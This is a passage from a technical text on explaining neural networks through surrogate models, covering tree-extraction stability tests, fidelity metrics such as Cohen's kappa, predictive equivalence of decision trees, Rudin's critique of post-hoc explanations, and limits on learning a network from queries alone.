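Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, settle near ties by drawing more queries. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference in estimated Gini gain between the leading question at a node and a rival, based on $n$ queries. For large $n$ it approximately follows a bell curve around the true difference, with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the program can estimate $\sigma$ from the same queries. A second sample of $n$ queries would give its own difference, $\hat\Delta^*$. Since both vary, the variance of $\hat\Delta^*-\hat\Delta$ is $2\sigma^2/n$.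 The estimated chance that the second sample would favour the rival is then

$$p = \Pr\!\left[Z > \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\hat\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right],$$

where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. If $p$ is above a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, the program needs more queries. The ratio $\hat\Delta/\sigma$ should stay about the same as the sample grows, so the right-hand side grows with $\sqrt n$. Write $Z_p$ for the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $p$. The sample size that should bring the chance of a reversal down to $\alpha$ is

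$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the two values are $Z_{0.05}=1.645$ and $Z_{0.3}=0.524$, so $n'$ is about 9,800. If $p$ is 0.45, meaning the two questions are almost tied, $n'$ is about 171,000. The program draws the extra queries and tests again. This may take several rounds because $p$ is an estimate.

A node usually has many rivals to the leading question. The chance that at least one of them would win in a second sample is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the program adds up the values of $p$ and compares the sum with $\alpha$. Ten rivals with a chance of 1% each give a sum of 10%, which exceeds a tolerance of 5%. The sum tends to overstate the risk, because the scores of neighbouring thresholds on one feature rise and fall together. To keep the list short, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker consider only thresholds that lie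 between values in the training data, and drop rivals that fall far behind. If two questions are exactly tied, more queries cannot separate them, so the program stops at a maximum number of queries per node and takes whichever question is ahead at that point.

### How many queries it takes

In a simulation with five features, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker extracted 100 trees from one forest at each of three limits on queries per node. The trees became more alike as the limit rose from 10,000 to 100,000, and at a million all 100 had the same structure. These conditions were favourable because the true function was almost a tree itself.

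They then used eight real data sets, with a limit of 500,000 queries per node and $\alpha=0.1$. For comparison, they fitted trees to a single sample nine times the size of the training set, without adding queries at lower nodes. Two trees counted as the same only if they had the same feature and threshold at every node.

| Data set | Single sample: different trees in 100 | Single sample: most common tree | With the test: different trees in 100 | With the test: most common tree |
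|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

With the single sample, nearly every repetition gave a new tree. Much of the improvement probably comes simply from using more queries, since the single sample for the depression questionnaire had 4,500. The test also helps identify which nodes need more queries.

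The tolerance applies to each question separately, and these trees have up to 31 questions. If each question independently had a 95% chance of coming out the same in a second sample, the whole tree would come out the same only about 20% of the time ($0.95^{31}\approx 0.2$). For several of the data sets, the whole tree came out the same much more often than this, even with the looser tolerance of 10%, so the test is probably stricter than it needs to be.

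The extra queries made the trees more stable but no more faithful. In the simulation, fidelity was about 95% under all three limits. The 2024 journal version of *Approximation Trees* likewise found no change in fidelity on the real data when the limit changed. Someone who checks only fidelity therefore won't notice when the sample is too small for the tree's structure to be stable.

In most of these experiments, the model being explained is a forest. The journal version adds an experiment with a neural network that had a single hidden layer of five units and classified breast tumours. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 queries made the trees more stable for this network too. Trees fitted to a single sample were slightly more stable for the network than for a forest, because the task was easy and most of the network's output probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

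Bastani and colleagues measured stability by extracting ten trees from their diabetes-risk forest and counting how often corresponding nodes in two trees had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 queries, the average share of matching nodes was 0.52 for their method, which samples afresh at each node, and 0.22 for born-again trees, which use rejection sampling. With 20,000 queries, the shares were 0.67 and 0.25, so about a third of the nodes still differed even with their method. Their convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the trees' outputs and gives no rate.

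### Comparing whole surrogates

The test in *Approximation Trees* works only for surrogates that a program builds one question at a time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare finished surrogates, so their procedure also works for rule lists and algebraic formulas. It generates many candidates, for example by fitting 100 trees to 100 different samples, and groups them by structure. Two trees have the same structure if they use the same features at the same nodes, even if their thresholds differ. The procedure then draws a new sample and finds the candidate with the smallest average loss on it. The difference between that loss and another candidate's is again approximately normal, so the procedure can estimate the chance that another sample would reverse their order. It increases the sample size as before, up to a limit of 100,000 queries.

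The table gives the share of 100 repetitions in which the most common structure appeared.

| Data and surrogate | With 1,000 queries | After the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses, tree | 44% | 100% |
| Breast masses, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Breast masses, formula | 66% | 83% |
| Cell nuclei, tree | 11% | 94% |
| Cell nuclei, rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Cell nuclei, formula | 48% | 95% |

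They report that the older test did much worse on the cell nuclei, where its most common tree appeared in only 14% of repetitions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker got 69% on breast cancer data with a higher limit and different settings, even though they also required the thresholds to match. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on how many queries the explainer can make.

Larger surrogates are much harder to stabilise. For $N$ candidates, let $\eta$ be the smallest gap in expected loss between any two of them, divided by the standard deviation of that gap on a single query. Zhou, Xu and Hooker prove, assuming that the gaps are exactly normal, that the chance of needing another round after $n$ queries is at most $N e^{-n\eta^2/2}$ times a factor that grows very slowly with $N$. The number of queries needed is therefore roughly proportional to $\log N/\eta^2$. With 30 features, the seven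 questions of a depth-three tree can be assigned features in $30^7$, or about 22 billion, ways. A depth-seven tree has 127 questions, which makes $\log N$ about 18 times as large. The gap $\eta$ also shrinks, because many large trees are nearly equivalent, and halving it quadruples the number of queries. On the cell nuclei, the procedure seemed to add no stability at depth seven.

### Different trees with the same outputs

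Two trees can look different and still give the same outputs. Structural stability is the chance that two samples yield the same tree. Functional stability is how often the two trees, $g_1$ and $g_2$, give the same output, $\Pr_{x\sim P}[g_1(x)=g_2(x)]$.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A model outputs 1 exactly when conditions A and B both hold. One tree tests A first and then B, and another tests B first and then A. The two trees agree on every input. A common way to score a feature's importance is to add up the gains from the tests on it. If A and B are independent and each holds half the time, the first test has a gain of 0.125 and the second has a gain of 0.25. B therefore looks twice as important as A in the first tree and half as important in the second.

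The breast-mass trees are largely of this kind. The trees that appeared 44 and 18 times test shape and margin in opposite orders, then apply the same final test in each of the four resulting groups. They sort the masses into the same eight groups, so they make the same predictions unless chance changes a label at a leaf. The trees that appeared 20 and 9 times match each other in the same way, so the doctor's disagreement about shape and margin was mostly about their order. These 91 trees contain only two different sets of groups, which differ in a single test of the patient's age band.

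Duplicates like these are common among good trees. On four data sets, McTavish and colleagues listed every small tree whose training score was close to the best possible, and counted how many different functions the trees represented. The 12,785 trees for predicting rearrest represented 2,135 functions, and the 666 trees for predicting who would accept a coupon represented 55. These trees were fitted to data, not to a network's outputs, but a surrogate comes from the same class of trees.

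Lu and Lee argue that an exact tie between two questions doesn't matter, since either choice is reasonable. This is right if people only use the tree to make predictions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker similarly concede that a tree which replaces the original model can explain its own predictions even if chance helped to shape it. But someone who reads the tree to learn about the network will probably treat the first question as the most important, and that conclusion should not depend on the sample.

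One remedy is to report the function without the order. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a minimal list of conditions sufficient for each answer, such as "A and B", and prove that two trees have equivalent lists exactly when they agree on every input. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, shows that this conversion takes exponential time for some trees and can give wrong results if two requirements are not met. Comparing two trees directly is much easier. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the trees are equivalent if every box in one has the same label as the boxes it overlaps in the other. For two trees of depth three, this means checking at most 64 pairs. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, extend such checks to large collections. Their program returns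 an input on which two trees differ, if there is one, and the explainer can then check whether such an input would ever occur.

High fidelity guarantees some functional stability, because two surrogates that each match the network on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 10%. At 80% fidelity, about what Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's trees reached on real data, they could disagree on up to 40%.

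Fidelity guarantees nothing about a surrogate's structure, even when the surrogate is linear. If two features are almost equal, a surrogate can put all the weight on one or divide it between them, and its outputs will hardly change. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *$\phi$-Table*, prove that a surrogate can have high fidelity and unstable weights, or low fidelity and stable weights. They fitted linear surrogates to forests and then refitted them to resampled inputs. For California house prices, the surrogate accounted for 78% of the variation in the forest's output, but its weights moved by an average of 65% of their overall size. For bicycle rentals, it accounted for only 40%, and the weights moved by 13%.

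### When the stable tree is the wrong one

A stability test compares samples from the same $Q$, so it cannot detect that $Q$ is wrong. In the earlier example of a network with one input between 0 and 1, uniform queries led to the surrogate "1 above 0.6", which matched the network on only 52.5% of real inputs. The gain is about 0.40 for a threshold at 0.6 and about 0.03 for one at 0.05. With a gap this large, even a few hundred queries would give the same misleading tree almost every time.

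A less realistic $Q$ can increase stability. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker drew each feature independently, trees of depth three were more stable than when the queries stayed close to the data. They explain that independent draws cover more of the input space, which makes candidates easier to tell apart, though the candidates may differ on combinations of features that hardly ever occur.

Lu and Lee's method draws queries uniformly, repeats the choice of each question about 100 times, and keeps the feature and threshold that are chosen most often. In a simulation with two features, eight of the nine questions used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did in 97%. But when they explained a forest trained on 506 records of Boston house prices, one of the stable questions separated off large houses in less affluent areas, a group with only 1.2% of the records, or about six. In a tree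 for another kind of model, two of the questions led to branches with no real records. Lu and Lee sensibly recommend reporting the share of real data at each node.

Even a realistic $Q$ is only an estimate. The depression questionnaire had 836 respondents, and some questions still needed the full 500,000 queries. With $\alpha=0.1$, a gap in gain that takes 500,000 queries to confirm is about $0.0026\,\sigma$. Estimating $Q$ from only 836 people adds an error of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{836}$, or $0.035\,\sigma$, which is more than ten times as large. The winning question would probably win again with the same $Q$, but data from another 836 people could easily reverse the result. When two questions are this close, showing the reader both would be more informative.

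All of these tests also keep the original model fixed. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker did not examine whether retraining the model on a different sample would lead to a different tree. A different model may need a different explanation, so such a change wouldn't be an error, but it would matter to someone who hopes to learn about the world from the tree. Lu and Lee's two models were trained on the same Boston records, and both trees gave high importance to the size of a house and the social status of its area. But the forest's tree also ranked air pollution among the top three features, while the other model's tree ranked crime there instead.

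## What does a high fidelity score show?

A surrogate can have high fidelity without showing how the network decides, even when the surrogate is stable and its test inputs are realistic. People who build a surrogate usually report its fidelity, and readers tend to take a high score as proof of how the network decides.

### Agreement by default

As the earlier comparison with constant answers showed, a surrogate can score well without using its input at all. If a network screens patients for a disease and gives the answer "no" for 88% of them, always answering "no" has a fidelity of 88%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two sets of judgements, corrects for agreement of this kind:

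$$\kappa = \frac{F - C}{1 - C}.$$

Here $F$ is the fidelity, and $C$ is the agreement expected if the surrogate answered "yes" at random, at the same overall rate. $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

A surrogate with 90% fidelity might flag 6% of patients while the network flags 12%. By chance, both would flag 0.7% of patients ($0.12 \times 0.06$) and both would clear 82.7% ($0.88 \times 0.94$), so $C$ is 83.4% and $\kappa$ is about 0.40. The two models agree on flagging only 4% of patients. The surrogate therefore misses two thirds of the patients the network flags, and those are probably the ones a doctor wants to know about.

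Kappa and the simpler comparison to a constant answer can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose another surrogate flags 24% of patients, including all of the 12% that the network flags. Its fidelity is 88%, no better than always answering "no", but its $\kappa$ is 0.60. Despite its false alarms, this surrogate would be more useful to the doctor than the one with 90% fidelity. It seems safest to report, alongside any single score, how many of the network's positives the surrogate finds and how many of the surrogate's positives are false.

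Published scores often omit this correction. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023), for example, defines a surrogate's fidelity to a classifier as the share of their predictions that match. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for studying models through surrogates made of one-question decision trees, also relies on overall agreement. It warns that this measure may be inadequate when the classes are imbalanced or some mistakes are more serious than others.

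Kappa does not remove the agreement that arises because two models are both usually right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 95% model must agree with the 75% model on at least 70% of cases, and can agree with the 55% model on at most 60%. This higher agreement does not make the 75% model a better copy of the 95% model, since neither of the less accurate models learned from it.

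Stanton and colleagues measure this effect by training a second student in the same way on the outputs of an unrelated network and checking how well it matches the original network. In their experiments with image classifiers, this second student often matched the original network nearly as well as the student trained to imitate it. For a tree surrogate, an easier check is to measure how often a tree fitted to the correct answers agrees with the network. TREPAN's results don't include this figure.

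### Fidelity to the network and truth about the world

A surrogate with high fidelity may still be a poor description of the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies this with a linearity score, which measures how well the best linear surrogate $g$ matches a network with numerical outputs:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The score is 1 if the network's output is exactly a linear function of its inputs, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

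On data about medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had a fidelity score of 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs accounted for 78%. Despite its high fidelity, the surrogate accounted for only 67%, less than the directly fitted linear model.

The linear model fitted to the actual costs has the smallest squared error of any linear model on the inputs used for fitting, so a linear surrogate could not have been more accurate there. Whatever makes the network more accurate than a linear formula must therefore be in the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate leaves out, which means the surrogate cannot explain that advantage.

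The gap is oddly large, though. If both linear models use the same inputs, the surrogate's extra error equals the linear trend left in the network's errors. That trend would make up 11 of the 13 percentage points that the network fails to account for, so adding a linear correction to the network would raise the share it accounts for from 87% to 98%. More likely, part of the gap comes from an imperfect fit or from differences between the fitting and test data.

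Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income, and tested it on that middle range and both ends. The errors in the table are root-mean-squared, measured against actual prices.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
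| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle-income and highest-income homes, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network for the middle-income homes and more accurate for the highest-income ones. Fidelity collapsed for low-income homes, even though the surrogate predicted their actual prices slightly better than those of middle-income homes. Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to highly nonlinear behaviour of the network. Fidelity can also be low because the network predicts similar prices for the homes in a group, since calculating the score involves dividing by how much those predictions vary.

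Medical researchers sometimes hope to learn new facts about patients from a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models trained with data from a large stroke trial. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, query each model and write a surrogate for it. On average, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect, such as a pair of symptoms that together raise the risk more than they do separately. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

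After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held. An ordinary regression scan of the same data, which doesn't involve explaining a model, did about as well (30%). Liu and Yang conclude that much of what a flexible model contains beyond the known risk factors is noise, which a faithful description of the model also includes.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect surrogate of a perfectly accurate network would not justify claims about causes. Accuracy compares the network's outputs with what happened, and fidelity compares the surrogate with the network. Neither provides evidence about what caused the outcome. For example, if a network predicted storms perfectly from barometer readings, the rule "a storm is coming if the needle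 falls" would be a perfect surrogate, even though the needle doesn't cause storms. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided theory or further experiments then support them.

### Same outputs, different reasons

A high fidelity score does not show which features the network relies on, which is what many readers want to know. Suppose a network uses only feature A, and feature B has the same value as A in 95% of real inputs. A surrogate that uses B in place of A will match the network on at least 95% of those inputs, but its explanation will be wrong for all of them. If A and B are equal in every real input, testing on real inputs cannot show which one the network uses.

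An explainer can test whether the network uses A or B by changing B, leaving A alone, and querying the network. But such inputs never occur in reality, and the network's outputs on them are arbitrary, as with the conflicting diabetes fields. Another network trained on the same data might rely on B. In such cases, which feature the network uses depends on its behaviour outside the reference distribution $P$, so it can't be determined from a fidelity score measured on $P$.

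Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the real example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that uses race could closely match such a tool even if the tool did not take race as an input.

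Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This seems right, but the summaries can still be important. If black defendants receive higher scores than white defendants of the same age with similar records, that is relevant to whether courts should use the tool, however it computes the scores.

Small changes in sampling can also change the apparent reasons while fidelity barely changes. In the census experiment described earlier, Burger also noted which feature had the largest weight in each local surrogate. Drawing a new sample by the same method put a different feature first in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately, which hardly affected fidelity, did so in 20%. Choosing between these surrogates by fidelity would in effect mean choosing the main reason at random for some of these people.

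### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin also argues more generally that "explanations must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the network on every input, it could replace the network. If we still need the network, the surrogate must therefore be wrong on some inputs. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong for a tenth of inputs, and if we cannot tell which tenth, we cannot trust the explanation in any given case. Rudin thinks we then cannot trust the network either.

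Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of the first step. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a surrogate and a network match on every input, they compute the same function and so have the same complexity. A surrogate with lower complexity must therefore differ from the network on at least one input.

This theorem is limited in two ways. It is about the complexity of the function, not the number of weights, so a huge network that computes a simple rule has a short and perfect explanation. Also, the input on which a simpler surrogate fails may never occur. Rao therefore separates the largest error on any input from the average error over a distribution of inputs, which can be tiny.

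Higher fidelity often makes a surrogate harder to read. Liu and Yang's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and accounted for 97.6% of the variation. For comparison, they fitted a simpler surrogate with 42 terms, which accounted for 95.9%. They accept that a clinician could not take in the longer surrogates at a glance.

The usual reply to Rudin compares surrogates with simplified models in science. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the objection in three premises:

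- The surrogate computes a different function from the network.
- It matches the network's outputs imperfectly.
- A model with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the network.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, which is false, and its predictions are only approximate. It still helps people understand gases because it captures a real pattern and scientists know when it works.

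The comparison depends on that last condition. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already written that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They added that research on explainable AI generally avoided the testing needed to learn this. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations against Rudin on the same condition, that users remain aware of where and how the explanations differ from the model.

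Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false simplification is not necessarily a problem, and asks whether it distorts anything that matters. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often distort things that matter. Those methods mostly explain single predictions, so the finding does not transfer directly to global surrogates, but the same test can be applied to them.

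A surrogate published with only a 90% fidelity score does not meet the condition in this reply, and Rudin's argument applies to it. But someone who can query the network can often find out where the errors are. Suppose a tree has 90% fidelity and all its errors fall in one leaf, which receives 20% of inputs and is wrong about half of them. The tree then matches the network on the other 80%, and people can treat that leaf as unexplained. For a single input, they can run both models and compare the outputs. This addresses the worry about not knowing which tenth of inputs the tree gets wrong, but matching outputs do not show that the reasons match, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

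How much this matters depends on the purpose. A surrogate that is right about most inputs can still help reveal possible flaws, as Tan and colleagues' credit curves did. It is much less suitable for telling a loan applicant why the bank refused. As Fleisher points out, if the bank cites low income but based its decision on something else, the applicant has not received the explanation they are owed.

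Rudin recommends using a readable model instead. On tables with meaningful features, such a model is often about as accurate as a complex one. For example, a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS. This is good advice for someone choosing a model, but an auditor who has to examine a network that a company already uses cannot follow it.

### Why fidelity can be low

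A low score can have causes other than the network being too complicated for a readable model. Stanton and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 categories, then trained a second network of identical design on its outputs. The second network could have copied the first exactly by arriving at the same weights, but even with many extra synthetic images, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. With a much smaller network and handwritten digits, the same procedure gave more than 99% agreement.

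In the photograph experiments, the student often failed to match the network even on the images used to train it. In a smaller version, agreement on those images was 79% after the standard 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the original network's final weights and random ones. Training still ended in a poor match when the original weights made up 25% of the mixture, but it produced a nearly perfect copy when they made up 37.5%. This shows that a good solution existed but training could not reach it from an ordinary starting point.

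The same failure could affect readable surrogates trained by gradual adjustment, such as Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees. Greedy tree learners can miss a good tree for a different reason, because they don't look ahead. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares avoids both problems because a formula gives the best fit directly.

We can narrow down the cause by measuring fidelity on the queries used for fitting, on new queries from the same distribution $Q$, and on real inputs from $P$.

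| Fitting queries | New queries from $Q$ | Real inputs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | too little capacity, or a poor search for the best surrogate |
| high | low | low | too few queries for the surrogate's capacity |
| high | high | low | $Q$ differs from $P$, as with the credit card tree |

If fidelity is low on all three, the explainer can allow the surrogate more capacity, and try another fitting method if that does not help. If the surrogate fits only its own queries, more queries should help. Bastani and colleagues found that drawing new inputs at each node greatly reduced this overfitting in larger trees. They suspect that overfitting also explains why their rule lists and decision sets were much less faithful to the pole-balancing controller than their tree was. Those methods required dividing the controller's four inputs into bins, which produced 28 inputs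 and gave the surrogates more chances to fit accidents of the sample.

The student's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely it copies the original network. When Stanton and colleagues used a small set of images to distill a network into another with the same architecture, the student was more accurate than the original, so it can't have copied the original exactly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance for language models.

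### How to test a surrogate

For a useful test, the explainer must first decide which inputs the explanation should cover, then find real examples of them that were not used in the fitting and preferably not used to train the network either. In Burger's terms, the test should use the evaluation distribution ($P$), not the fitting distribution ($Q$).

The raw score also needs a baseline. Burger's target-model skill compares the surrogate $g$ with a simple reference model $r$:

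$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)},$$

where $D$ is the average disagreement with the network on the evaluation inputs. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the reference is better. Kappa has the same form, with random answers at the surrogate's own rate as the reference. If the reference is always "no", the screening surrogate with 90% fidelity has a skill of $1 - 0.10/0.12$, or 0.17.

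In Burger's experiment on two crescents of points, the average skill relative to a constant probability was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but only 0.26 close to the point. The same calculation works for a global surrogate, using the leaves of a tree or groups of patients as the regions.

Scores by region can reveal errors that barely change an overall score. Liu and Yang altered some of their stroke models to underestimate the risk for between 6% and 13% of patients. The change lowered the predicted log-odds of a bad outcome by one unit, which divides the odds by about 2.7. Suppose such a flaw affects 10% of patients, and the network's log-odds have a variance of 2.25. A surrogate that omits the flaw but is otherwise perfect loses at most $0.1 \times 0.9 / 2.25$, or 4% of the variation, so it could still score 0.96.

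Each region also needs enough real cases. If a surrogate matches the network on 90% of 30 patients, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about three for 400 patients. Someone without real inputs can calculate the score under several plausible distributions and report the range, though the true figure may lie outside it.

Burger recommends separately reporting fidelity, how realistic the queries are, and how sensitive the explanation is to sampling, because the importance of each depends on the use. No general threshold separates good surrogates from bad ones.

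Finally, the explainer should test each statement taken from the surrogate. In Liu and Yang's study, the language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, so its audits were informative about the models. But it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these on the models, and 60% of them failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those that failed described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described effects that were absent from the models, even though the surrogates from the same runs were highly faithful. Such checks require only more queries to the network, not data on patients' outcomes.

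## How much can be learned about a network from queries alone?

Checking a suspected flaw takes few queries because the explainer already knows which inputs to try, but finding a flaw that nobody suspects can take many more. Queries alone can be insufficient because the revealing inputs are too rare, because turning the answers into a readable surrogate takes too much computation, or because the explainer doesn't know which inputs occur in practice.

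### Rare inputs

Suppose the network behaves unusually in a region that has probability $p$ under the query distribution $Q$. One random query misses the region with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is about $e^{-pn}$. To see at least one input from the region with confidence $1-\delta$, the explainer therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

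queries. For a region with a probability of one in a million and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 3 million. The 10,000 queries that Marton and colleagues used for each tree would have a 1% chance of including even one input from such a region. Conversely, 10,000 queries without a surprise rule out, with 95% confidence, only unusual regions with a probability above 0.03%.

If $Q$ matches the distribution of real inputs, a region this rare hardly affects fidelity. But a service that handles ten million requests a day would still receive about ten from that region.

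Choosing queries instead of drawing them at random sometimes greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the network's output switches from 0 to 1 at one unknown threshold. The explainer can query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the switch, and repeat. Twenty queries locate the threshold to within a millionth, while random sampling would take millions.

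This works because the explainer knows there is exactly one switch. If the network instead outputs 1 only in an interval one millionth wide, every query outside the interval returns 0 and doesn't indicate where to look next. No strategy can guarantee finding the interval with far fewer than a million queries.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the explainer knows that a function of $d$ yes/no features outputs 1 for exactly one of the $2^d$ possible inputs, and wants to find that input. An opponent who hasn't yet chosen the secret input can answer 0 to every query. Each answer rules out at most one input, and as long as two remain, either could be the secret one. The explainer may therefore need $2^d - 1$ queries. That is seven queries for three features and about $10^{30}$ for 100 features, which would take about 40 trillion years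 at a billion queries a second.

Unlike the opponent, a real network is fixed before the queries begin. But if the explainer follows a fixed plan, the last input on the opponent's list defines an ordinary function that would have given the same answers, so the plan does as badly on that function. Choosing the queries at random only halves the number needed on average.

Even a single unit can compute such a function, with a weight of 1 for every feature that is on in the secret input, a weight of −1 for every other feature, and a threshold that only the secret input reaches. Someone who could inspect those weights would find the secret input immediately.

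Yet a surrogate that always outputs 0 disagrees with any of these functions on only one of the $2^d$ inputs, so its fidelity under uniform inputs is almost perfect. This is consistent with Angluin's bound, which applies to an explainer who must be right about every input, because fidelity averages over inputs and gives the secret one almost no weight.

If the secret input accounts for half of real inputs, "always 0" has a fidelity of about 50%, but a few random draws from the reference distribution $P$ will almost certainly include that input. If 300 draws from $P$ don't include it, they show with 95% confidence that it makes up less than 1% of real inputs. The input is harder to deal with when it is rare but still matters, or when it is common in $P$ but the explainer cannot draw from $P$.

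Angluin also considers a stronger kind of question, called an equivalence query. The explainer proposes a complete function and asks whether it is correct, and if it is not, receives an input on which it fails. If the explainer proposes "always 0", the only possible counterexample is the secret input, so one question is enough. Running a network cannot answer such a question, but Angluin shows that random testing can stand in for it. The explainer tests each proposed surrogate on random inputs, treats any disagreement as a counterexample, revises the surrogate, and stops when one passes. If test number $i$ uses

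$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + i \ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

inputs, the chance of ever accepting a surrogate with an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. For an error of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the first test takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993. The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the test inputs, so tests on uniform inputs would nearly always accept "always 0".

### Functions of a few features

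Queries do very well when the output depends on only a few features, even if the explainer doesn't know which ones. Theorists call a function that depends on at most $k$ of its $d$ features a $k$-junta. Suppose a network has 1,000 yes/no features and its output depends on exactly three of them. The explainer can find the function as follows:

1. Query random inputs in pairs until the two outputs in a pair differ.
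2. The two inputs differ in about 500 features. Change half of these in the first input to match the second, and query the result. The output now differs from that of one of the two original inputs, so keep that pair and repeat. After at most ten queries, the two inputs differ in a single feature, which must affect the output.
3. Repeat both steps with pairs that agree on the features already found.
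4. When all three features are known, query each of their eight combinations.

The halving takes at most 30 queries and the final table takes 8. Finding the pairs takes at most about 36 on average, because a random pair always has at least a one-in-eight chance of giving different outputs. The total is about 75 queries, out of $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, and doubling the number of features adds three queries. In general, the number of queries grows as $k \log d$ plus $2^k$.

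The method produces an exact copy of the function, so the copy is accurate under every input distribution. This is consistent with Angluin's bound, because the function with one secret input depends on all $d$ features, which makes $2^k$ equal to $2^d$. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, applies the result to neural networks and notes that the architecture doesn't matter, since the method uses only the network's outputs. However, the network must depend on only a few features. A trained network will probably respond slightly to many features that are irrelevant to its task, in which case it would not be a $k$-junta for any small $k$.

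The same task is much harder when the auditor cannot choose the queries. An auditor who has only a log of past inputs and outputs could test every set of three features against it, but with 1,000 features there are 166 million such sets. There are about $10^{23}$ sets of ten features, while an auditor who can choose queries needs little more than the 1,024 queries that fill the final table.

Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, shows that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography relies, is as hard as cryptographers commonly suppose. If so, no polynomial-time method can learn every function of $\log d$ features from random examples under every input distribution. (A method is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power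 of the problem's size.) The best known method takes time $d^{O(\log d)}$, and under the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, no method can reduce that exponent by much more than a factor of $(\log\log d)^2$. This applies even if the learner may return its answer in any form, readable or not.

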